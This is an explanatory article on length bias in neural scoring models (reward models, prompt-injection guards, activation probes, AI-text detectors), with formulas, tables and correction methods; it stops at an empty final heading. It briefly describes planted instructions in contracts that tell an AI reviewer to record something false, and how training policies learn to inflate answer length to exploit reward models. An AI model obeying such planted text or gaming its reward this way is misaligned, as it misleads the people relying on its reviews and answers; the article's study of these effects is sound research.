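# Length bias in neural text-scoring models, and why long texts are more often flagged as anomalous or adversarial

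## Text scores, thresholds and what counts as length bias

A text-scoring model is a neural network that takes a text and returns a number. The number may be a rating of an answer's quality, the probability that a machine wrote an essay, or the probability that a document contains an attack on the software that will process it. In many such models the number also depends on the text's length, so two equally good answers of different lengths may get different scores, or a detector may flag only one of two equally harmless documents. Researchers call this dependence length bias. It has more than one cause, and it makes some detectors flag long texts too often and others short ones.

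Much of the research concerns three types of model. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model further. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers usually build one. They attach a small output layer to a language model so that it returns a single number, then train it on pairs of answers until the answer that people (or another AI) preferred tends to get the higher number. A prompt-injection guard is a classifier that detects instructions planted in text that an AI system will read, such as a contract clause directing an AI reviewer to record something false. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes for each piece of text on the way to its output. The language model computes these vectors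 anyway, so a probe adds very little computation.

### From a text to a verdict

Consider a contract on its way to an AI system that will review it, with a guard in front. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven guards in this position. The software first splits the text into tokens, the units that a language model reads, each a word or part of one. In CUAD, a public collection of 510 contracts filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the median contract has 6,434 tokens. Most of the guards take in only about 512 at a time. The software therefore cuts the contract into windows, stretches of fixed length that the guard scores one by one, and a contract of median length yields 13 of them. (Models split words differently, so even length is relative to the model: a second collection of 683 contracts filled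 10,054 windows under one tokenization and 12,185 under another.)

The guard gives each window a score between 0 and 1. An aggregation rule then combines the thirteen scores into one document score, using a sum, a mean, a maximum or a learned weighting. The system flags the text if the document score is above a threshold. Heimann and colleagues kept the vendors' default threshold of 0.5 and flagged a contract if any window's score exceeded it, which is equivalent to taking the maximum.

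The choice of rule can determine whether a text is flagged. Suppose twelve windows of a contract score 0.02 and the thirteenth scores 0.70. A system that uses the maximum, 0.70, flags the contract, while one that uses the mean, 0.07, lets it pass. If the thirteenth window contains a planted instruction, the mean misses it because the harmless windows pull the score down, an effect known as dilution. If it contains an oddly worded indemnity clause, the maximum produces a false alarm. Dilution can also occur within a single window. Heimann and colleagues scored planted instructions first alone and then inside contracts. A guard called ProtectAI v1 scored three of four typical prompt attacks above the threshold when they were alone, but flagged only 2% of the contracts that contained those three.

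Activation probes go through the same steps at a finer grain. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes for Google's Gemini models in which a prompt of n tokens produces n activation vectors x₁, …, xₙ at a middle layer. The simplest probe multiplies each vector by a learned vector w and averages the results:

score = (1/n) · (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

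Other rules use the same token scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists the highest token score, the score at the last token, and the highest average over any run of T consecutive tokens.

Detectors of machine-written text often start from a different token score, the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If a model assigns four successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had faced four equally likely tokens. Machine text tends to be more predictable than human text. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) measured an average log-probability per token of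 −3.00 for machine text and −3.46 for human text in passages of 200 tokens, or perplexities of roughly 20 and 32.

### Errors and how to count them

The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate texts that a model flags. It is hard to interpret without its unit, because the rate per window and the rate per document can differ widely. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar gap for guards that screen what software tools return to an AI agent. One guard, PIGuard, flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs. Because a task usually involves several outputs and one flagged output is enough to stop it, PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

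The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of texts with the target property that the model fails to flag. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. The choice of aggregation rule can also greatly reduce one type of error while increasing the other. On prompts approaching a million tokens, Kramár and colleagues found that an averaging probe missed 99.13% of attacks and flagged 0.5% of harmless prompts, while one probe based on maxima missed no attacks but flagged 43.97% of harmless prompts.

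A developer can choose a threshold by scoring a calibration set, a collection of texts known to be legitimate, and setting the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, perhaps 1%, score above it. About the same share of new legitimate texts will score above the threshold if they resemble the calibration set, but the share may be different for texts of another length.

AUC (area under the curve) is a measure that needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) applies AUC to uncertainty scores, where it is the probability that a correct answer gets a lower uncertainty than an incorrect one. Because AUC compares randomly chosen texts, differences unrelated to the property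 being detected also affect the result. Heimann and colleagues found that a contract's score after an attack was inserted depended strongly on its score before, so they compared each altered contract with its own original.

### The definition of length bias

Suppose a guard processes 1,000 legitimate texts, 900 short and 100 long, and flags 1 of the short texts and 9 of the long ones. Its overall false-positive rate is 1% per document, but the rate is about 0.1% on short texts and 9% on long ones. The overall rate is an average of those two rates, weighted by the mix of lengths, so it depends on the mix as well as on the guard. With the same guard and threshold, a law firm whose legitimate documents were half short and half long would see a rate of about 4.6%.

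The general definition follows from the example. Let S be the score, L the length of the text and Q the property that the score should measure, such as the correctness of an answer or the presence of an attack. A model is free of length bias if, for every threshold τ and every value q,

P(S > τ | Q = q, L = n) is the same at every length n.

This means that among texts of equal quality, or equally harmless texts, the distribution of scores does not change with length. For harmless texts, the expression is the false-positive rate at length n, which Janga and Zhan write as α(τ, n).

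The condition applies to the whole distribution of scores, so checking the average is not enough. Janga and Zhan tested Binoculars, which detects machine-written text by comparing perplexities from two language models. Its average score on human text was the same at every length they tried. Yet a threshold set to flag 5% of human passages of 200 tokens flagged 29.4% of those of 10 tokens. The scores of short passages varied more around the same average, so more of them crossed the threshold.

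In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ask only that length make no difference to a reward model's score when the correctness of the answer is fixed. They tested this on school mathematics, where a correct solution can be terse or wordy. They took correct solutions averaging 171 words and had a language model expand them to an average of 477. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to an incorrect one equally often in both versions. An older model chose the correct solution more often when it was wordy, while several newer models chose it less often when it was wordy and could rank a concise wrong solution above a wordy correct one.

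A looser definition is also common. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes length bias as the tendency of reward models to give long responses high scores regardless of how helpful they are. This definition covers only bias in favor of long responses, so it would exclude the newer models in the mathematics test.

Even under the stricter definition, a difference between length groups does not show that length causes it. The 100 long texts in the example might be contracts and the 900 short ones emails, so legal language could be setting off the guard. Separating the two explanations requires varying length while keeping the source of the text constant. Heimann and colleagues did this with 300 passages from the middle of contracts, scoring each at 24 lengths from 2 tokens upwards. Most guards almost never flagged the passages at any length.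 Prompt Guard 1's flag rate fell by 37.3 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens, so in this case short fragments caused the false alarms.

### When length carries real information

Longer answers may deserve higher scores because they say more. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, while information mass usually grows with length. The judge, a 2023 version of GPT-4 that is now several generations old, preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones and ordinary answers to concise ones. An answer repeated three times, which adds length but no information, won less than half of its comparisons with the original.

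So length alone was not enough to make the judge favor a text. However, the test does not fully isolate length, because repetition is itself a fault, and the penalty for it could have outweighed a mild preference for length. The later mathematics test avoids this problem by expanding the solution instead of repeating it.

How much of the association between length and score is legitimate depends on what the score is meant to measure. A reward model that prefers the longer of two correct answers is biased if it is meant to measure correctness, but part of that preference is accurate if it is meant to measure how useful the answer is to a reader. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for long ones.

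In attack detection, a longer document has more room for a planted instruction. If every page carried the same small risk, a twenty-page document would carry nearly twenty times the risk of a single page, and a model that estimated the probability of attack correctly would give longer documents higher scores, including harmless ones. This is length bias under the definition above. Accurate prediction across all documents can therefore conflict with equal treatment of harmless ones. It is hard to say whether this happens in practice, because Heimann and colleagues report few documented cases of planted instructions in real contracts, so the assumption of a constant risk per page is untested there.

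### Learned shortcuts and the sources of the bias

A model can also learn to use length as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the standard account, in which a shortcut is a decision rule that does well on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails on data of a different kind. In their best-known example, an image classifier recognizes cows by the grass around them and fails when the cow stands on a beach. Researchers still haven't agreed on a formal definition. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) contrasts the 2020 account with a causal one, in which a shortcut is any feature whose correlation with the label is not causal and so becomes unreliable when the data-generating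 process changes.

Length fits both accounts. If the attacks in a guard's training data were mostly long documents and the harmless examples mostly short chat messages, a classifier could score well by counting tokens. The usual held-out test would not reveal this, because it would have the same imbalance. *UNMASK* (2026) lists a real case from a dataset for testing whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. A second sentence more than 1.5 times as long as the first is associated with the label "neutral", although neutrality has nothing to do with length.

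Training data is thus one source of length bias. When classes differ in length, classifiers tend to exploit the difference; *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes this of transformers, the standard architecture of language models. A second source is the way token or window scores are combined, which can change the distribution of document scores as the number of tokens or windows grows, even if no single token score is wrong. The third is the limit on input size, which forces the software to cut off the end of a long text or score it in pieces. Liu's test followed the detectors' documentation, cutting texts off for most detectors and scoring them in pieces for a few.

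These sources can all bias scores against short texts as well as long ones. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that human texts wrongly flagged as AI-generated averaged 221 words, while those correctly passed averaged 421. Averaging a score over tokens doesn't determine the direction of the bias either. In Janga and Zhan's experiment, a plain log-probability score, with its threshold set at 200 tokens as for Binoculars, flagged only 1.0% of 10-token human passages, well under the intended 5%. The average score of human text fell further below the threshold as passages got shorter, and the detector lost most of its ability to detect short machine texts.

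## Why quality scorers prefer longer answers

Reward models learn much of their preference for length from the pairs of answers in their training data. Hu and colleagues found that the preferred answers were generally longer than the rejected ones in 14 widely used datasets of such pairs. The difference is often small, but training can turn it into a steady reward for every extra token. A language model trained on those rewards may then write answers twice as long.

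### How pairs of answers become a weight on length

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. Developers usually turn scores into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by paired comparison. It makes the probability that answer a beats answer b the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The predicted chance that one answer beats another is 50% if their scores are equal, 73% if it leads by 1, and 88% if it leads by 2. For each labeled pair, training computes a loss, −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer), and adjusts the network to reduce the total. The loss is close to zero when the model scores the preferred answer far above the rejected one, and large when it does the reverse. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt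 would leave it unchanged.

We can split the score into merit q and a length term, r = q + β·L, where L is the number of tokens. When two answers have equal merit, their scores differ by β times the difference in length. If the longer of two equally good answers wins 60% of the pairs that differ by 100 tokens, the log-odds of winning are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, so the fitted β is about 0.004 per token. An answer with 500 extra tokens then scores about 2 points higher and, under this model, wins about 88% of the time. The same 2 points would offset a deficit in merit large enough to make an answer of equal length lose 88% of the time.

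The training loss is the same whether annotators preferred longer answers for their extra content or because they took length as a sign of effort. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that many different reward functions explain the same set of preferences. An irrelevant feature can therefore be indistinguishable from a relevant one, and collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't solve this.

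The 88% also assumes that every extra token adds the same 0.004, whether the answer has 50 tokens or 5,000. A neural network need not behave that way, and some of Hu and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. They had GPT-4 answer 805 prompts at five lengths, and a GPT-4 judge compared each set with the same reference answers, which averaged 364 words. The win rate rose from 20.7% at 146 words to 47.3% at 355, 62.6% at 541 and 71.2% at 708, then fell to 67.0% at 913. In log-odds, each extra word added about 0.006 over the first step, 0.003 over the second and 0.002 over the third, then subtracted about 0.001 over the last. If the first step's rate had held throughout, the win rate at 913 words would have been 96%.

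The weight also varies between datasets. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) fitted this kind of logistic equation to the choices of several reward models. On a dataset labeled "utilitarianism", every model preferred the longer candidate, with a β of 0.07 to 0.14 per token. A candidate ten tokens longer would then win 67% to 80% of otherwise equal pairs, and one 500 tokens longer would win practically all of them, so β describes a scorer only over the range of lengths in the data. A clear preference for length doesn't always change many verdicts, though. The models' accuracy at equal length stayed within 0.03 of their raw accuracy.

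### Essay scoring as the early case

Researchers on automated essay scoring faced the problem decades before reward models existed. Ellis Page's 1966 system scored 276 high-school essays using 32 features, and its scores had a multiple correlation of 0.65 with human scores, as Beigman Klebanov and Madnani recount in *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (2020). Advocates of such systems at first defended them by how closely they reproduced human grades. Perelman writes in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that this defense proved insufficient. One weakness is that if human grades rise with length, a program can agree with the graders largely by counting words.

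*Beyond Essay Length* (2004) found that e-rater99, an early version of the Educational Testing Service's essay-scoring program, explained little of the variation in human scores on essays from the TOEFL English test beyond what length alone could predict. A later version, e-rater01, did significantly better. Neural scorers may also rely on length, even though they aren't given it as a feature. Jeon and Strube (2021), in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, suggest that these systems may learn this from the correlation between length and score in the standard data.

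Human essay scores can correlate strongly with length. On ASAP 2.0, a collection of graded essays, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between human scores and word count. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* found that length affected highly trained raters' scores even after accounting for the writers' language proficiency. Part of that effect could still come from better-developed arguments or fuller examples, which raters should also reward.

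Scorers that don't learn from human grades can err in the other direction. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) tested four small language models without training them on graded essays. In eleven of twelve combinations of model and prompting method, the models underrated long essays relative to short ones. A baseline that converted length into a grade agreed with the human graders better than any of the models. It reached 0.523 on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

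The language model in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* didn't over-reward length on ASAP 2.0 either, but on the ELLIPSE collection its scores followed length somewhat more closely than the human scores did. A scorer fitted to human grades tends to reproduce their association with length, while one that works from instructions may show a weaker or stronger association.

### How much of the reward was length

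In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how length affects reward models and the language models trained with them. They used seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama, now several generations old, and three sets of preference pairs. For each set, they trained a reward model and then used it to train a policy, the language model that produces the answers. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that makes high-scoring answers more probable while penalizing drift from the starting model.

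Sorting the answers from before and after PPO into buckets 20 tokens wide separates the effect of length on reward from other effects. If the average reward rises within a bucket, the answers have improved in some way other than length. The rest of the reward gain comes from a shift toward longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | human annotators | upvotes on technical answers | automatic generation |
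| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

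On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain came from anything other than longer answers. That estimate is rough because few answers after PPO were as short as those before it, so the length buckets hardly overlapped. When a stronger penalty on drift from the starting model held the average answer to 120 tokens, the share not due to length rose to 15%. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so making them longer could add less.

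The last row of the table comes from an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting policies did about as well as policies trained on human or other preferences. Language models simulating human annotators judged both, so a bias toward long texts in those models could have produced this result.

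Another comparison makes that explanation less likely. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Answers from the policy trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged empty repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive.

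The WebGPT reward has a correlation of 0.72 with length, although the longer answer is preferred in only 55.7% of pairs. These figures are compatible because a correlation doesn't measure how much each token adds to the score. If a model learns little besides length, length will explain most of the variation in its scores even when β is small. The WebGPT reward model seems to have learned little else, since it chose the preferred answer in only 61.5% of test pairs.

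Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs of answers through training and found that the score difference stayed near zero for most of them. When the model did give the two answers very different scores, it usually favored the longer one, even when that was wrong. After they balanced the lengths in the training data, the correlation between length and score on RLCD was still 0.62, so unequal lengths within the pairs were not the only cause of the bias.

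The scores of more recent reward models correlate less with length. *PIKA* (2025) scored five answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and the longest answer scored highest for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. The correlation between length and score across all answers was 0.31. Fein and colleagues used five reward models, four of them recent, to score 64 answers per prompt, and the correlation within a prompt averaged 0.10 in absolute value.

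### Words or information

A correlation with length doesn't show whether a scorer responds to the number of words or to their content. Hu and colleagues tested this by splitting quality into desirability and information mass. They assume that quality is the sum of the two, and they estimate information mass by conditional entropy, a measure of how much information an answer contains given the prompt.

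The first experiment varied the desirability of answers while keeping their entropy roughly constant. GPT-4 wrote biased, illogical, inconsistent and toxic answers, and the judge preferred ordinary answers to all of them. Long answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost clearly, which is hard to explain if the judge's preferences depended mainly on length.

They then varied how much information the answers contained. Concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons against GPT-4's ordinary answers, while detailed answers won 65.8%. Ten reward models scored the same three kinds of answer, and all ranked the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest.

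The two sets of results fit the proposed split, but they don't show how large each part is. Asking for more detail changes the content as well as the length, and a detailed answer may also be more accurate or better organized. GPT-4 also wrote the answers it judged, so some of its judgments may reflect a bias toward its own style. Hu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study.

### How optimization enlarges a small preference

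A reward model with a slight bias toward length does limited harm when it only compares two existing answers. The effect grows when a policy is trained to produce whatever scores highest. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the reward r minus λ times a measure of drift from the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues give the known solution, in which the ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by exp(r/λ), then rescales the results to sum to 1.

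In the earlier example of two equally good answers, the longer one has 500 more tokens and so gets about 2 more points of reward. With λ = 1, ideal training multiplies the probability of the longer answer relative to the shorter one by about 7. The factor is about 55 with λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 with λ = 0.2. Real training stops short of this ideal, but it shifts probability in the same direction.

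Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, measured the effect in current practice. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on prompts from a public collection of human preferences, with a recent reward model as the scorer. Their baseline was ordinary group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. With this training, Qwen3-8B's average answer on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and the model's score rose from 77.2 to 90.6.

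The extra length seems to have been unnecessary for that gain, since a variant that scaled down the reward of longer answers reached 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens. On a second chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, ordinary GRPO lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 40.1 to 33.9 while the average answer grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) also reports that Qwen3-4B wrote substantially longer answers when trained without length control than when trained with it.

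GRPO helps explain this growth because it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers in a group are equally good, their rewards differ only by β times the difference in their lengths, and the division cancels β. A tiny preference for length then changes the policy as much as a large one would. The size of β matters only when the answers differ in quality.

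The scorer in these runs, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, is one of the newer models that overcorrected against wordy solutions in Fein and colleagues' mathematics test. But on RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, its scores correlated positively with length (0.27). The direction of its bias evidently depends on the kind of text. Lamparth and colleagues argue more generally that a reward model's reliance on length depends on both the model and the texts it scores. Measuring that reliance on a fixed test set may therefore be a poor guide to how the model scores the answers a policy learns to write.

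Answers can grow longer after training even when the scorer isn't biased toward length. Li and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers, where a learned preference for length couldn't affect the reward. Its solutions grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens on one test, MATH-500, while its accuracy stayed at 92.1%, but they shrank on another, AIME 2024. Li and colleagues attribute growth in this setting to long chains of reasoning that slightly improve the odds of a correct answer.

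An improvement in win rate can be at least partly real even when answers also get longer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, also lengthens answers. Hu and colleagues found that DPO made one 70-billion-parameter model's answers 45% longer and raised its win rate by 8.3 points. Against reference answers of similar length, the gain was still 7.0 points.

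### Do people simply prefer fuller answers?

A scorer that favors fuller answers is doing its job if people want fuller answers. Hu and colleagues gave their comparisons to 25 people who work with language models, and the results partly support this view. People chose the concise answers over the ordinary ones only 10.8% of the time, less often than the GPT-4 judge did. They chose the detailed answers 61.6% of the time, slightly less often than the judge, so people favored detail too.

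People don't always prefer longer answers. In one example, where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, the judge chose an answer of several hundred words, while people chose a much shorter one. People preferred the concise answers 29.6% of the time when the reference answers were about the same length, compared with 10.8% when the references were longer. The lower rate was therefore partly due to the difference in length, or to the extra content in the longer references.

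*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) offers evidence that longer answers can score higher because they are more complete. Six language-model judges graded answers against a list of criteria. Among answers to the same question, the median correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge, and the longer answers tended to cover more of the criteria. But the judges gave nearly equal mean scores, 0.875 and 0.868, to three sets of answers averaging about 230 characters and three averaging about 520. Different language models wrote the short and long sets, so this comparison doesn't hold content fixed.

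Few experiments vary length while holding content or quality fixed. Singhal and colleagues do the opposite, using buckets that hold length fixed and let content vary. Hu and colleagues' test with repeated answers comes close to varying length alone. *Penalizing Length* (2025) studied models that estimate translation quality, using groups of texts constructed to have equal true quality at different lengths. These models mostly gave longer translations lower scores.

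Fein and colleagues' mathematics test fixes correctness but not content, since the expanded solutions contain more explanation, which a reader may well prefer. It is still the clearest case of a preference that the objection can't excuse. When correct and incorrect solutions both had ordinary lengths, the older reward model, based on a network called DeBERTa, was no better than chance at telling them apart. It chose the correct solutions at a high rate once they were wordy, so it was rewarding the wordiness of solutions whose correctness it couldn't detect.

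## Methods for removing length from quality scores

Suppose again that a score is the sum of merit and a length term, r = q + β·L. A correction should remove β·L and leave q. Developers can attempt this in the training data, in the loss, in the finished reward model, in comparisons between language models, or during reinforcement learning. In each case they need to estimate how much of the score is due to length. If they overestimate it, the corrected scorer favors short answers, an error known as overcorrection.

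Dividing a score by length is an easy way to overcorrect. In this example, each token adds 0.004 to the score:

| Answer | Merit q | Tokens L | Score r | r divided by L | r minus 0.004·L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5 | 500 | 7.00 | 0.014 | 5 |
| Concise answer | 5 | 100 | 5.40 | 0.054 | 5 |
| One-line reply | 1 | 10 | 1.04 | 0.104 | 1 |

Dividing the score by length ranks the one-line reply first, although it has by far the least merit. Because (q + β·L)/L equals q/L + β, division turns the length term into a constant but also divides the merit by length, so a short answer beats an equally good long one. Subtracting β·L recovers the merit q exactly if the rate β is right. At 0.02 per token instead of 0.004, the full answer would drop to −3.00, below the one-line reply's 0.84.

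### Changing the training data or the loss

Length-balanced sampling changes the mix of training pairs so that length is a poorer guide to which answer people preferred. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, sort the pairs into those where the preferred answer is at least as long as the rejected one and those where it is shorter. If these groups make up shares f⁺ and f⁻ of the data, the new share of the first group is

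exp(f⁺/τ) / (exp(f⁺/τ) + exp(f⁻/τ)).

The developer chooses τ, and a low setting makes the imbalance worse. A 60/40 split becomes 55/45 with τ = 1 and 51/49 with τ = 5, but 88/12 with τ = 0.1. The formula balances only the number of pairs, so preferred answers could still be 200 tokens longer in one group and only 20 tokens shorter in the other. Balancing had only a limited effect when Singhal and colleagues tried it.

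Another option is to add a linear length term to the quality score q during training. The developer fits q + β·L to the preferences, where L is the answer's length in tokens, and then discards β·L. However, the network that produces q takes the whole answer as input, so q can also learn the effect of length. If the preferences imply an effect of 0.004 per token, β = 0.004 with a q that doesn't depend on length fits them exactly as well as β = 0 with the whole effect inside q. The developer therefore has to set β in advance or restrict what q can learn.

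Zhang and colleagues fix the coefficient, which they call ρ. Their loss for a pair is

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − ρ·ΔL),

where σ is the logistic function and ΔL is the preferred answer's length minus the rejected answer's. They subtract the same ρ·ΔL when they later use the scores. A flexible network could cancel this penalty by learning to add ρ per token, so the benefit depends on the network not doing so fully. In their experiments, the reward models selected data for training a language model. That model performed worse when they dropped both the balanced sampling and the penalty. Setting ρ to zero or making it very large also hurt performance.

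Two-headed reward models restrict q instead. ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues published in 2024, has two output heads on a shared network. Training pushes one head's score to correlate with length and the other's not to, and developers discard the length head before reinforcement learning.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, apply a similar idea to process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution rather than the whole. They first lengthened steps by duplicating text or having a language model rewrite them, keeping the meaning and correctness the same. The longer versions consistently scored higher. Their correction trains a second network, the bias estimator b, beside the step scorer r. Besides the usual penalty for misjudging correctness, the loss includes

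λ₁·corr(r, L)² − λ₂·corr(b, L)².

This pushes the scorer's correlation with length toward zero and the estimator's away from zero. Noise in the estimator's input makes it harder for b to pick up the meaning of the step. The final score is

(r − c)·σ(b) − α·L,

with constants c and α that the developer sets. Zheng and colleagues call this a counterfactual correction because it aims to subtract the score that a step of the same length would get if its correctness counted for nothing. But if b rises with length, the first part of the formula lowers the scores of longer steps only where r is below c, so the choice of c matters.

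The method was tested by using it to choose the best of 16 solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 language model. Accuracy rose from 44.8% to 49.2% on MATH500 and from 71.0% to 73.8% on GSM-Plus, while the chosen solutions became 44% and 38% shorter. With two other models writing the solutions, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points. Subtracting α·L alone gave accuracies of 44.8% and 71.5% with Llama's solutions and shortened them by only 11% and 8%, so most of the improvement came from the other components.

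### Correcting a finished reward model

A developer who can't retrain a reward model can still adjust its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues do this with local regression. They collect scores for many answers and estimate the average score m(L) at each length L, giving more weight to answers of similar length. They then subtract this average from an answer's original score r, so the corrected score is r − m(L). Since m doesn't have to be a straight line, the method doesn't assume that every token adds the same amount to the score.

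Lamparth and colleagues retested this correction on five reward models with answers to AlpacaEval prompts. The average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers, but rose from 0.10 to 0.12 among answers to the same prompt. After the correction, the four newer models all tended to give higher scores to shorter answers to these prompts. On school mathematics, all five corrected models tended to give higher scores to longer answers, and the accuracy of one model's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

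Fitting one length correction to scores from different prompts can penalize longer answers even when the scorer ignores length within each prompt. Suppose a scorer gives 1 point to both answers to a factual question, which have 100 and 200 tokens, and 3 points to both answers to an essay prompt, which have 500 and 600 tokens. A straight line fitted to the four scores rises by 0.47 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting that line makes the longer answer to each prompt score 0.47 points below the shorter one. A local curve follows the data more closely, but it still can't separate the effect of length from differences between prompts whose answers overlap in length.

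Local regression did even worse in Zheng and colleagues' tests on process reward models. With solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 44.8% to 39.0%, and the chosen solutions became 6% longer.

Fein and colleagues correct the model's activations instead. They take the final-layer activation vector h at the last token of each answer, average it over wordy correct solutions, and subtract the average over concise correct solutions. After scaling to length 1, the difference is a direction p that stands for wordiness. They then remove this component from every answer's activations before the reward model computes its score:

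h′ = h − (p·h)p.

If the output layer is linear with weights w, this changes the score by −(w·p)(p·h). Wordy answers lose points if the model rewards wordiness (w·p > 0) and gain points if it penalizes wordiness (w·p < 0), so the same procedure can correct either bias.

The table gives the results for five reward models. The accuracy gap is the rate at which a model prefers a correct solution to a wrong one when the correct solution is wordy, minus the rate when it is concise.

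| Reward model | Accuracy gap on school mathematics, in points | Length correlation on RewardBench 2 | Length correlation within AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | 0.611 → 0.067 | 0.168 → 0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 0.369 → 0.441 | −0.061 → −0.011 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 0.296 → 0.305 | 0.065 → 0.032 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 0.465 → 0.496 | 0.088 → 0.041 |
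| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 0.267 → 0.305 | 0.134 → 0.087 |

The mathematics gap narrowed for every model, though the change was not statistically significant for Skywork-Llama-8B. On RewardBench 2, the correction nearly eliminated DeBERTa's correlation with length. It significantly raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation and barely changed those of the two Skywork-Qwen models. Skywork-Llama-8B's result is unclear because the published confidence interval, 0.256 to 0.298, doesn't contain the estimate of 0.305.

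Fein and colleagues expected small increases in the newer models because these models had penalized wordy mathematics, and removing that penalty should raise the scores of longer answers. That explanation fits the formula, but RewardBench 2 doesn't hold quality fixed, and the newer models' scores already rose with length on it. The increase could come from either removing a penalty or adding a bias.

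The AlpacaEval column is more encouraging, since it compares answers to the same prompt. Those results required new directions p, which Fein and colleagues built from the longest and shortest answers to a separate set of AlpacaEval prompts, and they acknowledge that the choice of data matters. A single direction may also miss part of the length signal. When they removed one direction in a related test and trained a classifier to tell the long answers from the short ones, its AUC was between 0.51 and 0.66 for four of the models, but 0.77 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

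The correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, with AllenAI-Llama-8B losing 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues' statistical test allowed for a loss of up to 5 points, so it couldn't rule out losses of this size. They also had each model choose the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, and the correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other four models changed by more than 0.2 points.

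### Adjusting comparisons between language models

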